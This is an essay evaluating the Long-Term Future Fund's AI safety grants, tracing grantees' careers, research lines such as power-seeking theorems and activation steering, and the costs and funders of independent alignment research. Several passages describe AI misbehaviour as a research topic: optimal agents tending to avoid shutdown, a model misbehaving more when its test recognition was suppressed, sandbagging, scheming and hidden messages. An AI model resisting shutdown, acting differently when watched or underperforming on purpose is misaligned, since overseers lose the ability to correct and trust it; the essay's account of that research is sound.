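A 2019 LTFF grant supported Alexander Turner during his PhD. His best-known paper from those years is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), written with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and his supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli. People had long argued informally that an AI system with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and keep its options open. Turner and his coauthors proved a version of this for simple mathematical environments.

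Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and its reward depends only on which state that is. If the four rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them to the states, and shutdown gets the highest in 6. In the other 18, or 75 percent, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the figure would be 99 percent. The theorems extend this kind of counting to environments where the agent moves through many states and some choices leave more options open than others.

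The argument relies on counting possible goals, but training does not pick a goal at random, and trained systems do not act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli addressed the optimality problem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022) by assuming only that changing a system's settings could redirect it toward many different outcomes. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind argued in 2023 that, under some simplifying assumptions, the result could also apply to trained agents.

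Turner has largely moved on from this work. He later wrote in a forum comment that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the first paper, though he still endorsed the second, and that he didn't trust people to use the results carefully. Researchers still cite the theorems to explain why capable AI systems might resist being switched off. The grant therefore contributed to an influential paper, but citation counts don't reflect its main author's view that people misuse it.

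### Activation steering

Turner's next well-known line of work was a way to change a model's behavior without retraining it. In the simplest version, a researcher runs a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. The difference between them is a steering vector. While the model is processing some other text, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

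*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Here *h* stands for the normal activations, *h*₊ and *h*₋ for the activations from the two prompts, and *c* for the strength of the change. With a suitable *c*, the model's output becomes noticeably more affectionate. Turner's team described this on LessWrong in May 2023, after a similar experiment on a network that solved mazes.

Individual grants helped, but they don't fully explain where the idea came from. The LTFF supported Turner's team, but its $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid came after the main research was finished and was meant to turn the posts into academic papers with the help of outside writers. The grant produced two preprints, neither of which had appeared in a journal or at a conference when Zhang and colleagues published their report. Academic researchers were also working on the problem. Nishant Subramani and colleagues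 had extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, and Kenneth Li and colleagues published a related method for making models more truthful in June 2023.

Steering is now an ordinary research tool. Nina Panickssery and colleagues (2024) made it more reliable by averaging over many pairs of prompts. Researchers working with Anthropic used similar vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to monitor and control traits such as flattery. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it used steering to suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios.

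Steering has been less successful as a dependable control. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) found that its effect varied widely between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods in AxBench (2025) and found that telling the model what to do worked better than any of the internal methods they tested.

The LTFF's managers worried instead that better steering could make AI more commercially attractive and so speed up its development. Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision, but said the fund often found such cases difficult.

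### Learning-theoretic alignment

Vanessa Kosoy's research is further from practical use. She wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that could be used to prove that an AI system will behave well. She published her agenda in 2018, several years before her LTFF grant, so the grant supported work she had already begun.

One obstacle is that standard theories of learning usually assume the agent can represent the true state of the world as one of its hypotheses, and the real world is far too complicated for that. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. The agent considers every probability distribution consistent with the hypothesis and prepares for the worst one.

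For example, suppose a gambler knows that one slot machine pays back between 40 and 60 cents per dollar on average, and another between 10 and 90 cents. Someone who assumed the middle of each range would see no difference between them. An infra-Bayesian gambler chooses the first machine because its average is at least 40 cents. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) analyzes a general form of this problem, in which the gambler must learn the ranges by playing. She proved limits on how much the gambler loses while learning, compared with someone who knew the ranges from the start. Appel and Kosoy extended this to a wider class of decisions in 2025.

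The work is active and has produced proofs that other mathematicians can check, but no AI developer seems to use it. This is weak evidence about its value, since Kosoy intends it for future systems that need much stronger guarantees than today's. But without practical use to judge by, a funder has to rely on experts' opinions for even longer than with steering.

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal named Kosoy as one of seven public grantees who stood out as great. The others were Robert Miles, the academic David Krueger, the training program MATS, the AI risk podcast AXRP, a prediction market company and a forecasting tournament. Even in this favorable account of the fund, Kosoy is the only one of the seven who was living on a stipend to pursue her own alignment research. Bergal meant the list as examples rather than a ranking.

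### How to run a better evaluation

An evaluator would first need a complete list of grantees. The public records are incomplete because many grantees asked the fund to leave them out or hide their names. EA Funds could share the names in confidence and publish only the totals. That would also address Sempere's concern about embarrassing people.

The evaluator would then need to know what happened to similar people who got no grant. The best comparison is with applicants who just missed the Long-Term Future Fund's bar, since they probably differed little from those who just cleared it. The fund has its managers' scores and has already picked out its closest decisions for a public post, so it should be able to identify many of these people. The bar also rose from 2.0 to 2.5 after FTX's collapse, for reasons unrelated to any particular applicant, so the evaluator could compare people who scored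 between those figures shortly before the change with those who did so shortly after. Some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere, and the evaluator would have to record that.

Small sample sizes would limit this comparison. If 25 percent of near-miss applicants go on to do useful alignment research without a grant, the evaluator would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to 50 percent. Detecting an improvement to 40 percent would take about 150 in each, and the LTFF probably made fewer than 300 individual alignment grants in total. The evaluator would also learn little about the fund's strongest applicants, who were far above the bar. If most of the value comes from a few of them, the evaluator would have to study those cases separately and ask whether another funder would have paid.

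Experts should judge the research without knowing who did it or whether it had a grant. They will recognize famous papers, so blinding works best for less prominent research, which is also the hardest to judge from citations. Several experts should rate each piece, because informed people can disagree widely, as they have over sparse autoencoders. The experts should also be able to give negative scores, since the LTFF's managers told donors they couldn't offer strong assurances that the fund did no harm.

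The ratings should give credit for useful negative results. Joshua Clymer, for example, received $1,500 for computing power to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues reported that the models often did not, even when they seemed to have the necessary knowledge. Clymer produced a published benchmark and an answer to his question, though an evaluator who asked only whether his method worked might record a failure.

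This would be affordable. If three experts each spent two hours on every one of 110 grantees and 110 rejected applicants, at $100 an hour, the ratings would cost $132,000. That is about four times the LTFF's median research stipend, or 0.4 percent of the roughly $35 million it gave away.

EA Funds plans to include impact assessments in its reports on the Transformative AI Fund. It has not said whether it will follow up with applicants it turns down. It could make that much easier by asking for their permission on the application form.

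## What grantees did next

Most research stipends lasted about six months, so grantees soon had to find another source of income. Some took jobs, founded organizations, started doctorates or got another grant, and others left the field. Successful grantees are much easier to find, partly because employers list them on their websites.

### Joseph Bloom's route into government

Before he worked on AI, Bloom studied computational biology and spent two years as a data scientist at a startup that analyzed proteins. In February 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave him $50,000 to study decision transformers, models that choose actions by predicting the next step in a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, liked Bloom's first results and urged him to apply to AI safety organizations too. A reference told Larsen that Bloom had been among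 the top three participants in ARENA, a technical training course. Bergal and colleagues reported that Larsen expected Bloom to look for other funding if the LTFF rejected the application, and then for an engineering job at somewhere like Redwood Research.

Two Manifund regrantors added $25,000 that July. Bloom later wrote in a progress report on Manifund that he had published two unpopular forum posts and could not claim to have advanced the field much. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. Other researchers told him that his slow progress might be a reason to change direction. He asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed.

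Bloom then joined the MATS training program under Neel Nanda and wrote the code library that became SAELens. He did not take MATS's money, since his Manifund grant and a third grant, six more months of funding from Lightspeed Grants, covered his living costs. MATS's page on him now lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. His team recently published work on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

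Larsen's advice looks good in hindsight, since Bloom ended up in an organization, but the grants seem to have helped him get there. They paid for a project that disappointed him and then for the one he became known for. A funder who held him to his original plan would have prevented the second project. Nobody can separate the effect of the money from that of Nanda's mentoring, and Bloom might have found a similar job in 2023 if he had taken Larsen's advice straight away.

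### Two founders

Robert Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious, which is a separate question from alignment. He had a philosophy PhD from New York University and had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In October 2023 he was wondering whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, thought it absurd that someone so well qualified should hesitate, and gave him $7,200 (a rate of about $75,000 a year) to spend five weeks on research instead of job applications.

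A year later Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit concerned with the possible consciousness and welfare of AI systems. According to Manifund, it has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading model, Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Its five weeks of pay may well have kept him from taking a different job at the wrong moment, but they can't account for a career that began with a doctorate.

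Marius Hobbhahn received two LTFF grants in 2022: $30,103 in February for AI safety research, and $50,000 in May to test a program that encouraged promising people to enter the field sooner. He also took part in MATS. He runs Apollo Research, which launched in May 2023 with eight people and now has around forty.

In MATS's advertisement for its summer 2026 program, Hobbhahn wrote that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He was recommending the program to applicants, but his statement suggests that the LTFF's stipend was one of several contributions. The fund may also deserve some indirect credit, since it gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022.

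Hobbhahn later got his own regranting budget on Manifund and wanted to use it to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. He instead gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, and acknowledged on Manifund that this was not his intended use for the money.

### Jobs, doctorates and further grants

The LTFF gave Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 in October 2022 for six months of research on stopping AI systems from hiding messages in representations that people think they can read. He then led the independent paper on sparse autoencoders and later joined Anthropic, where he coauthored its 2024 study applying the method to a commercial model.

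Becker, who funded Long, received a $27,248 LTFF grant for five months of projects on helping civilization withstand disasters. He became a regrantor in 2023 and in 2025 joined the staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Manifund counts his career as a success for regranting, arguing that handing out grants helped train him.

Some grantees had arranged their next step before they applied. Conor McGlynn got $17,220 in June 2022 to prepare for work on AI governance before he started a PhD in science and technology policy at Harvard. An anonymous grantee got $14,488 in April 2023 to study AI safety before entering the British civil service that September. The LTFF can't take credit for either position, though its grants may have influenced what these people worked on there.

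The LTFF gave Vanessa Kosoy about $100,000 in late 2020 and the same amount in April 2023. She has had unusually steady support for someone without a conventional job. The LTFF has since closed, so anyone seeking similar support needs a different funder.

### Richard Möhn's four years

Möhn began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he ran experiments on interrupting AI systems while they learn. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he recalls spending much of that year looking for a job or internship at an alignment organization. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He started one programming project to persuade the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers, to hire him. After Ought turned him down for a job, he still improved some of its software.

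Paul Christiano then funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, which would make the total about $45,000. He wrote one program based on Christiano's ideas, drew up a list of 23 possible research projects, picked one, and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time.

His results weren't strong enough to persuade Christiano to continue. The LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund both rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp, a program where small teams work on research projects, had accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of the teams. But he could not find the money to support himself from March to May. He announced that he was leaving on March 12.

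Möhn blamed several things. His only degree was a bachelor's in computer science, and he knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field, though more about writing good software. He lived far from other alignment researchers and for family reasons did not want to move. He hadn't got to know people who could vouch for him to the fund managers. He also admitted to dawdling, which he didn't get under control until the start of 2020.

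His view of the main mistake kept changing. Two weeks after the post, he added that he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning instead of trying to produce results and get hired. By December he thought projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, perhaps programming language theory, which already interested him. Both explanations are plausible, and a funder couldn't easily have tested either in advance.

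Möhn stopped doing alignment research and planned to return to software, where he could tell when something worked. But he stayed in contact with the field. He coordinated applications for AI Safety Camp from late 2020, and in a later comment on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, he wrote about projects that "we're sponsoring" at Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that helps other people receive their grants.

Detailed accounts like this are rare. People who give up have little reason to publish one, and their funders have even less. Most presumably take another job and stop posting, so outsiders can't tell whether they quit, failed or moved to work they don't discuss in public.

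### From cases to rates

No one, including the LTFF, seems to have published a list of where LTFF grantees work now. A small sample shows how much can be learned from public sources. October 2022 is a useful month because it was the last before FTX collapsed, and the grantees have since had four years to settle. The sample is all 12 entries from that month in the table by Bergal and colleagues that paid for technical or conceptual AI safety research, or for training or a doctorate in it. Together they were worth about $704,000.

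Three of the 12 grantees are anonymous, so nobody outside the fund can trace them. At least four of the other nine held research posts, according to papers from 2023 and 2024: Cunningham and Anshuman Radhakrishnan at Anthropic, John Burden at Cambridge and Daniel Herrmann at Groningen. Any of them may have moved since, and Burden may have been at Cambridge before the grant. An evaluator could contact the remaining five, but it would be wrong to count them as failures in the meantime.

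The share of grantees the public cannot trace is probably more than a quarter. If each of the 52 grantees who asked to be left out received one grant, those grants and the unnamed entries make up about 37 percent of the fund's 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Names alone don't make grantees traceable, as Nuño Sempere's searches for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* showed.

Training programs have better figures, though each measures something different.

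| Group | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF research and training grants, October 2022 | Grantees whom later papers place in a research post | At least 4 of 12 |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | Co-founded an AI safety startup that is still active | 10% |
| AI Safety Camp participants | Became safety researchers and otherwise would not have | 5–10% |

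The two percentages for alumni come from MATS itself, which is very selective. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in a January 2026 episode of the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast, "Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community", that the latest program had accepted 4 or 5 percent of initial applicants. The LTFF accepted 37 percent of all applications in 2022 and early 2023. Many MATS fellows would probably have found work in the field anyway, so a funder shouldn't expect 80 percent of its grantees to do as well.

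The two groups also overlap. Several LTFF stipends paid MATS fellows to continue their projects, and MATS has not specified whether it counts people on such grants as working in AI safety. If it does, MATS could count six months on a stipend as a successful outcome, while the LTFF could treat the same six months as the starting point for tracking what grantees did next.

AI Safety Camp is less selective. It is part-time and mostly online, and its organizers want to give a chance to people whom programs like MATS overlook. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) of Arb Research estimated how many participants became researchers because of the camp. That is a much stricter test than counting everyone who now works in the field, and it explains much of the gap between their figure and MATS's. Their estimate was modest even though the organizers commissioned the assessment and commented on it before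 publication, and Yagudin had attended the camp.

The camp's own page on Manifund lists 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 new organizations among its alumni, but it omits the number of participants, so rates can't be calculated. Its projects have also raised about $1.4 million in later grants, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*. The LTFF gave about $179,000 of that, including $125,000 for one team studying neural networks. One alumnus went from a volunteer project at the camp to a follow-up grant from the LTFF, and then to a job at Apollo Research. He later wrote that his project was essentially continuing there.

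### What a grant does for a résumé

According to Kidd, the best people can always find jobs in AI safety. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI was doubling. Yet many people retrain to a moderate level and then cannot get hired. Fast-growing teams are short of managers (one person on the Anthropic team had 18 direct reports), so they want recruits who can soon lead others.

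Kidd thinks job candidates need technical ability, a piece of research with their name on it, and a reference from someone the employer trusts. A stipend gives someone time to work on the first two but doesn't provide a reference, because a fund manager who has read only an application and perhaps a final report can't describe what the person is like to work with. Möhn had nine months of funding and still lacked people who could recommend him, while Bloom gained a well-known mentor before his Manifund grant ran out.

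MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Of 123 respondents, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Satisfied alumni were more likely to answer, and respondents can't know what would have happened without MATS. But connections and references come from working with others, so a researcher working alone on a stipend would have to find them elsewhere.

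An applicant's earlier experience probably also matters more than the money. Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience do much better on average, and he advised many people to stay in academia and finish their degrees. The median MATS fellow is 27. About 20 percent have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15 percent have a PhD.

### Who risks more

A mid-career engineer usually gives up more money than a new graduate. Someone earning $150,000 a year who accepts a six-month stipend at 70 percent of that rate loses $22,500, then $12,500 for every month without pay afterwards. A new graduate with a $50,000 job offer might get the same rate from the fund and lose nothing at first.

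The graduate has more to lose in other ways. An engineer whose research fails can usually return to engineering, as Möhn planned to, with some savings and former colleagues as references. A graduate who spends the first year after university working alone may finish it with no employer's reference and little experience of working to someone else's standards. If the research also fails, the graduate has little else to show employers.

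A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said in 2023 that it welcomed applicants with three to ten years of job experience, or more. That seems sensible, since experienced people are better able to recover from a failed grant and more likely to have the management skills that Kidd says employers lack. He expects demand for those skills to grow as AI does more of the coding. He also thinks young people have one advantage, since they have often spent more time with the newest AI tools.

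However, engineers find it harder to return to software jobs the longer they are away. A six-month gap is easier to explain than four years with only nine months on a research grant, and having a family makes each further attempt at research more expensive. For both groups, the safest grant is one that produces work they can show an employer before the money runs out.

### When a grantee joins an AI company

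Funders disagree about whether it is good for a grantee to join a company like Anthropic. If the aim is to get more research done, Cunningham's move looks like a success, because at Anthropic he could apply the method he had used on small open models to a commercial one. Money limited what independent researchers could do. Bloom estimated that training a dozen sparse autoencoders on a very small model would cost at least $400, and that he could need two to five times his earlier budget of $10,000 for the year.

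If a donor wanted researchers who could criticize AI companies freely, a grantee's move to one of them is a loss. The donor may also have paid for training that a rich company could have afforded. A grantee hired to study safety might later change teams and help make models more capable, and the two kinds of work are hard to separate when a more dependable model is also more profitable.

Nobody knows how many LTFF grantees went on to work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. One forum user reviewed the profiles of more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, and estimated that 4.5 percent worked in such jobs. He relied on AI tools and quick personal judgments, and warned against reading too much into the results. MATS's alumni survey should provide a figure for its own fellows, but the published breakdown is unusable. It lists about 95 percent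 of 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and about 81 percent at leading AI companies, while the accompanying summary puts the share at safety organizations as low as 50 percent in some cohorts.

A funder could track outcomes better by recording each grantee's role as well as their employer, and by asking where they would have gone without the grant. Someone who leaves a well-paid job improving AI products, spends six months on a stipend and then joins a company's safety team has changed direction. If someone already had an offer from that team, the grant only delayed their start by six months.

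## How experimental research changed the independent path

A stipend used to pay for nearly everything an alignment researcher needed, because most of the work was argument and mathematics. Experiments on language models also take computing power, access to the models, engineering skill and advice from someone who has run similar experiments. A stipend gives a researcher time to learn engineering, but usually doesn't supply the rest.

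### What an experiment needs

*Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists questions that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, would like outsiders to study. One is under what conditions training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in other situations. To study this, a researcher could fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a small set of examples) and compare its behavior before and after.

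One such run proves little, because the result may depend on the examples, the model size or chance. Testing three sets of examples on four model sizes, with five repetitions of each combination, takes 60 runs. At $20 a run, the experiment costs $1,200. At $500 a run, which larger models might require, it costs $30,000, nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) median research stipend.

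The researcher also needs the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret and offer access through an API, which takes a prompt and returns the model's answer. With an API, a researcher can test whether a model gives false answers. Interpretability researchers need to see the activations that produced those answers, so they mostly study open-weight models.

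David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told the AI news site Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that some company employees say they have little more access than academics. The belief may therefore be exaggerated, but it still draws people toward companies and makes outside work seem less relevant.

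### Six months of theory and six months of experiments

MATS's advertisements are a useful guide to current costs because they list pay and computing separately. In summer 2026, MATS gave fellows $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. MATS says it then doubled the monthly computing budget for the autumn cohort, and it has doubled the maximum again for winter 2027.

| MATS cohort | Stipend per month | Computing per month |
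|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical tracks | $6,400 | Up to $8,000 |

Computing for a technical fellow at MATS can now cost two and a half times the fellow's stipend. Even on the non-technical tracks, the maximum for computing is higher than the stipend. Fellows on those tracks are unlikely to train large models, so MATS probably expects them to use AI tools heavily.

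Experiments can cost much less. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, made 77 small grants totaling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. According to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, most paid for computing or API credits so that people could test models, train small ones or repeat published safety research.

The next table uses the winter 2027 stipend to compare the cost of six months of different kinds of work.

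| Kind of project | Pay | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and proofs only | $38,400 | $0 | $38,400 |
| Small experiments, at BlueDot's average grant | $38,400 | $650 | $39,050 |
| Fine-tuning open models, with Thinking Machines' largest grant | $38,400 | $50,000 | $88,400 |
| Any technical project at MATS's maximum | $38,400 | $96,000 | $134,400 |

The last project costs as much as three and a half people doing theory. If a powerful GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, rents for $3 an hour, BlueDot's average grant would pay for one GPU for nine days, and MATS's monthly maximum would keep about seven running all month. Many projects need far less than the maximum, and none of these totals includes a mentor's time. But a funder that expected to pay only living costs would now also have to judge whether a computing budget was reasonable.

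### Training programs became the way in

In 2021, John Wentworth advised newcomers to read, publish a few posts and apply for a grant. A newcomer who wants to run experiments now has a good reason to apply to MATS first, because it provides funding, computing and a mentor together. Mentors and research groups in MATS's Summer 2026 program included Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. The cohort was MATS's largest to that date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

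The LTFF had already adapted to this change. In late 2024, Linchuan Zhang wrote that the fund was making fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers and expected that trend to continue. It planned to make more grants to people who were already successful in another career, or who had enough training to do useful research straight away, such as MATS fellows. More than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the fund, and many or most of those applicants were competitive.

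MATS did much of the LTFF's early screening. Fellows applied to the fund with a project, some results and a mentor who could write a reference, so its managers had much more evidence than a beginner's plan would give them. Beginners who applied without that training had to compete with these fellows.

MATS has since become a large funder of research itself. For summer 2026, it expected about 75 percent of fellows to continue in a fully funded extension of six to twelve months, which covers the period when earlier fellows would have needed an LTFF stipend. MATS says in a job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), that it has about 300 fellows a year and is growing.

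MATS now clearly supports several times as many people at a time as the LTFF's research stipends did in 2022 and early 2023, when they supported roughly 27. If 300 people a year each spend 12 weeks in the main MATS program, about 70 are there at any time on average. If 75 percent then stay for six more months, that adds about 110. These figures assume that the 75 percent applies to every cohort, and they include people working on governance and security.

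Getting into MATS has become harder. Transformer reported that applications had grown roughly twentyfold in three years. An analysis of MATS's selection data, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, shows slower growth over its five most recent cohorts.

| Cohort | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,184 | 878 | 1,454 | 1,296 | 2,210 |

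These applications nearly doubled between the first and last cohorts. The twentyfold figure may start from a much smaller early cohort, or include people who began an application but never finished it. In Cohort 10.0, the summer 2026 program, about 5 percent of the people who completed an application got a place.

Applicants also seem to have become better qualified for a while. The share with doctoral-level education rose from 20 percent in cohort 6.0 to 28 percent in 9.0. The analysis lists only 8 percent for 10.0, but its education figures for that cohort add up to 75 percent, so the drop may be an error.

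By Wentworth's definition, most MATS fellows are not independent researchers. Mentors help beginners avoid pointless projects, but the arrangement also lets about 100 mentors influence what hundreds of newcomers study. Critics quoted by Transformer worry about this kind of concentration. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

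MATS has also started a residency for longer projects, for up to 30 people a year. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, residents will get health insurance, a retirement plan and paid leave, and MATS will review their progress about every 12 weeks. One track is for people who want to start their own research agenda or organization. Residents get much of the freedom that Wentworth valued, without buying their own insurance or reapplying to a fund every few months. Applications for the next intake close on October 31, 2026.

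### Credits, fellowships and government grants

Several other programs offer outsiders some of what a stipend doesn't provide. Three of the best known differ in whether they pay living costs and in how easily someone without an employer can apply.

| | Thinking Machines grants | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | Up to $50,000 in credits | Stipend, API credits and a mentor | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
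| Pays living costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open to unaffiliated people | Yes | Apparently, with references | Yes, usually through a host organization |
| Length | Up to 6 months | Almost 5 months | Usually 6 to 24 months |
| Most recent deadline | September 25, 2026 | May 3, 2026 | September 10, 2025 |

All three deadlines have passed, so a researcher looking for support in October 2026 can't apply to any of them.

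Thinking Machines Lab has the simplest application. Under its *Safety Research Grants*, applicants sent a one-page summary, the CVs of those involved, and details of their organization if they had one. The company's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) allows individuals aged 18 or over to take part, except employees of most government bodies and people under US sanctions. Winners receive credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open-weight models, and can use them only on the approved project. Unused credits expire after 12 months.

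Tinker's terms have a drawback for researchers who want independence from AI companies. Researchers own their results, but they need the company's written approval to publish work that uses its materials or mentions it. The company encourages publication and may rarely refuse, but a researcher who used Tinker to find a serious flaw in one of the company's models would need its permission to publish a paper about the flaw.

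The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) invited researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company, and said it valued research ability more than credentials. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reported that applicants didn't need particular academic credentials. They did need references, which someone who has worked alone may struggle to get. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, and must produce a substantial result, such as a paper or dataset, by the end.

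OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems. Fellows can test how its public models behave, but they probably can't examine the models' activations. For interpretability research, they would probably have to use another developer's open model, which they could do without the fellowship.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* noted that OpenAI announced the program hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing proves little, since OpenAI must have planned the fellowship earlier. But outsiders on five-month placements can't replace a permanent team that works on unreleased models. Anthropic runs a similar program that provides funding, mentors and computing power, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

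The Alignment Project is much larger. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and other governments, companies and charities added to that. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. That average suggests most grants went to teams. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total, though OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers.

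UK AISI's rules for individuals were confusing. *How to apply* invited researchers from any "independent team worldwide", but *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organization throughout the funding. The same document, in answers from a webinar, welcomed independent researchers and said that a sponsoring organization would usually receive and manage their grant. The rules are compatible if the sponsor also employs the researcher, but someone planning to quit a job would have wanted written confirmation of that.

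Other conditions suited organizations better. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after a progress report, so either the host or the researcher must cover the first month. It doesn't pay for training, and warned career changers that it was less likely to approve them without evidence of successful work in the field. The usual minimum grant of £50,000, or about $67,000, is twice the LTFF's median research stipend. UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 and expects to offer more academic grants instead.

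An independent researcher can still ask for much less to run a small experiment. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits through a separate program and particularly wants applicants with little money or institutional support. It reviews applications every three months, so someone who needs $300 to check an idea this week might be better off paying for it themselves.

### Cheaper experiments and automated competitors

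With open-weight models, people working alone no longer need a company's permission to fine-tune a capable model or look inside it, and with services like Tinker, they don't have to set up their own machines. AI agents can also write and run code, so a researcher can describe an experiment, let an agent write the first version, and spend more time checking the results. This is most useful to people who have a good question but little programming experience.

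AI agents don't meet all of an experimenter's needs. They can criticize a plan, but a beginner may not know when the criticism is wrong. They may also increase the need for computing, since someone who can set up more experiments has to pay to run them. This could partly explain why MATS's computing budgets have risen much faster than its stipends.

AI companies can use the same agents with far more computing power and on models that outsiders can't examine. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Outside researchers would need to test how widely the claim in the title holds. If it holds for many kinds of failure, companies will be able to automate some of the work that independents now do by hand.

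Independent researchers probably face the most competition from AI agents on projects with a clear score to improve, such as making a model deceive users less often on a fixed test, because an agent can try hundreds of variations and keep the best. Independents have a better chance with questions where people disagree about what the score should be, or where the task is to find out whether a company's test measures what the company thinks it does. These questions require more judgment than a first project usually does, so the competition is likely to affect beginners before experienced researchers.

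The speed of change also makes a six-month grant harder to plan. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who funded some of the first independent researchers, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two. If he is right, a researcher who proposes an experiment in October may find by April that an AI agent can do it in an afternoon. A funder could reduce this risk by letting grantees change direction, as Joseph Bloom's funders did.

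### What became of conceptual research

When OpenAI announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it argued for funding theory outside companies. It wrote that companies have an advantage in research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, but no special advantage in many other kinds. It wanted outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas in case today's methods stop working. Yet for its own fellowship, OpenAI was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work.

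Funders still support theory. The Alignment Project had no preference between theory and experiment, and its topics include game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. MATS still has theorists among its mentors, including Abram Demski, who looks for applicants with both philosophical and mathematical skill. But much of the new money for theory pays for jobs and fixed-term posts.

The largest new employer may be the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, founded it that September with Andrew Critch, one of Alexander Turner's coauthors on the power-seeking theorems. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute hopes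 to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027.

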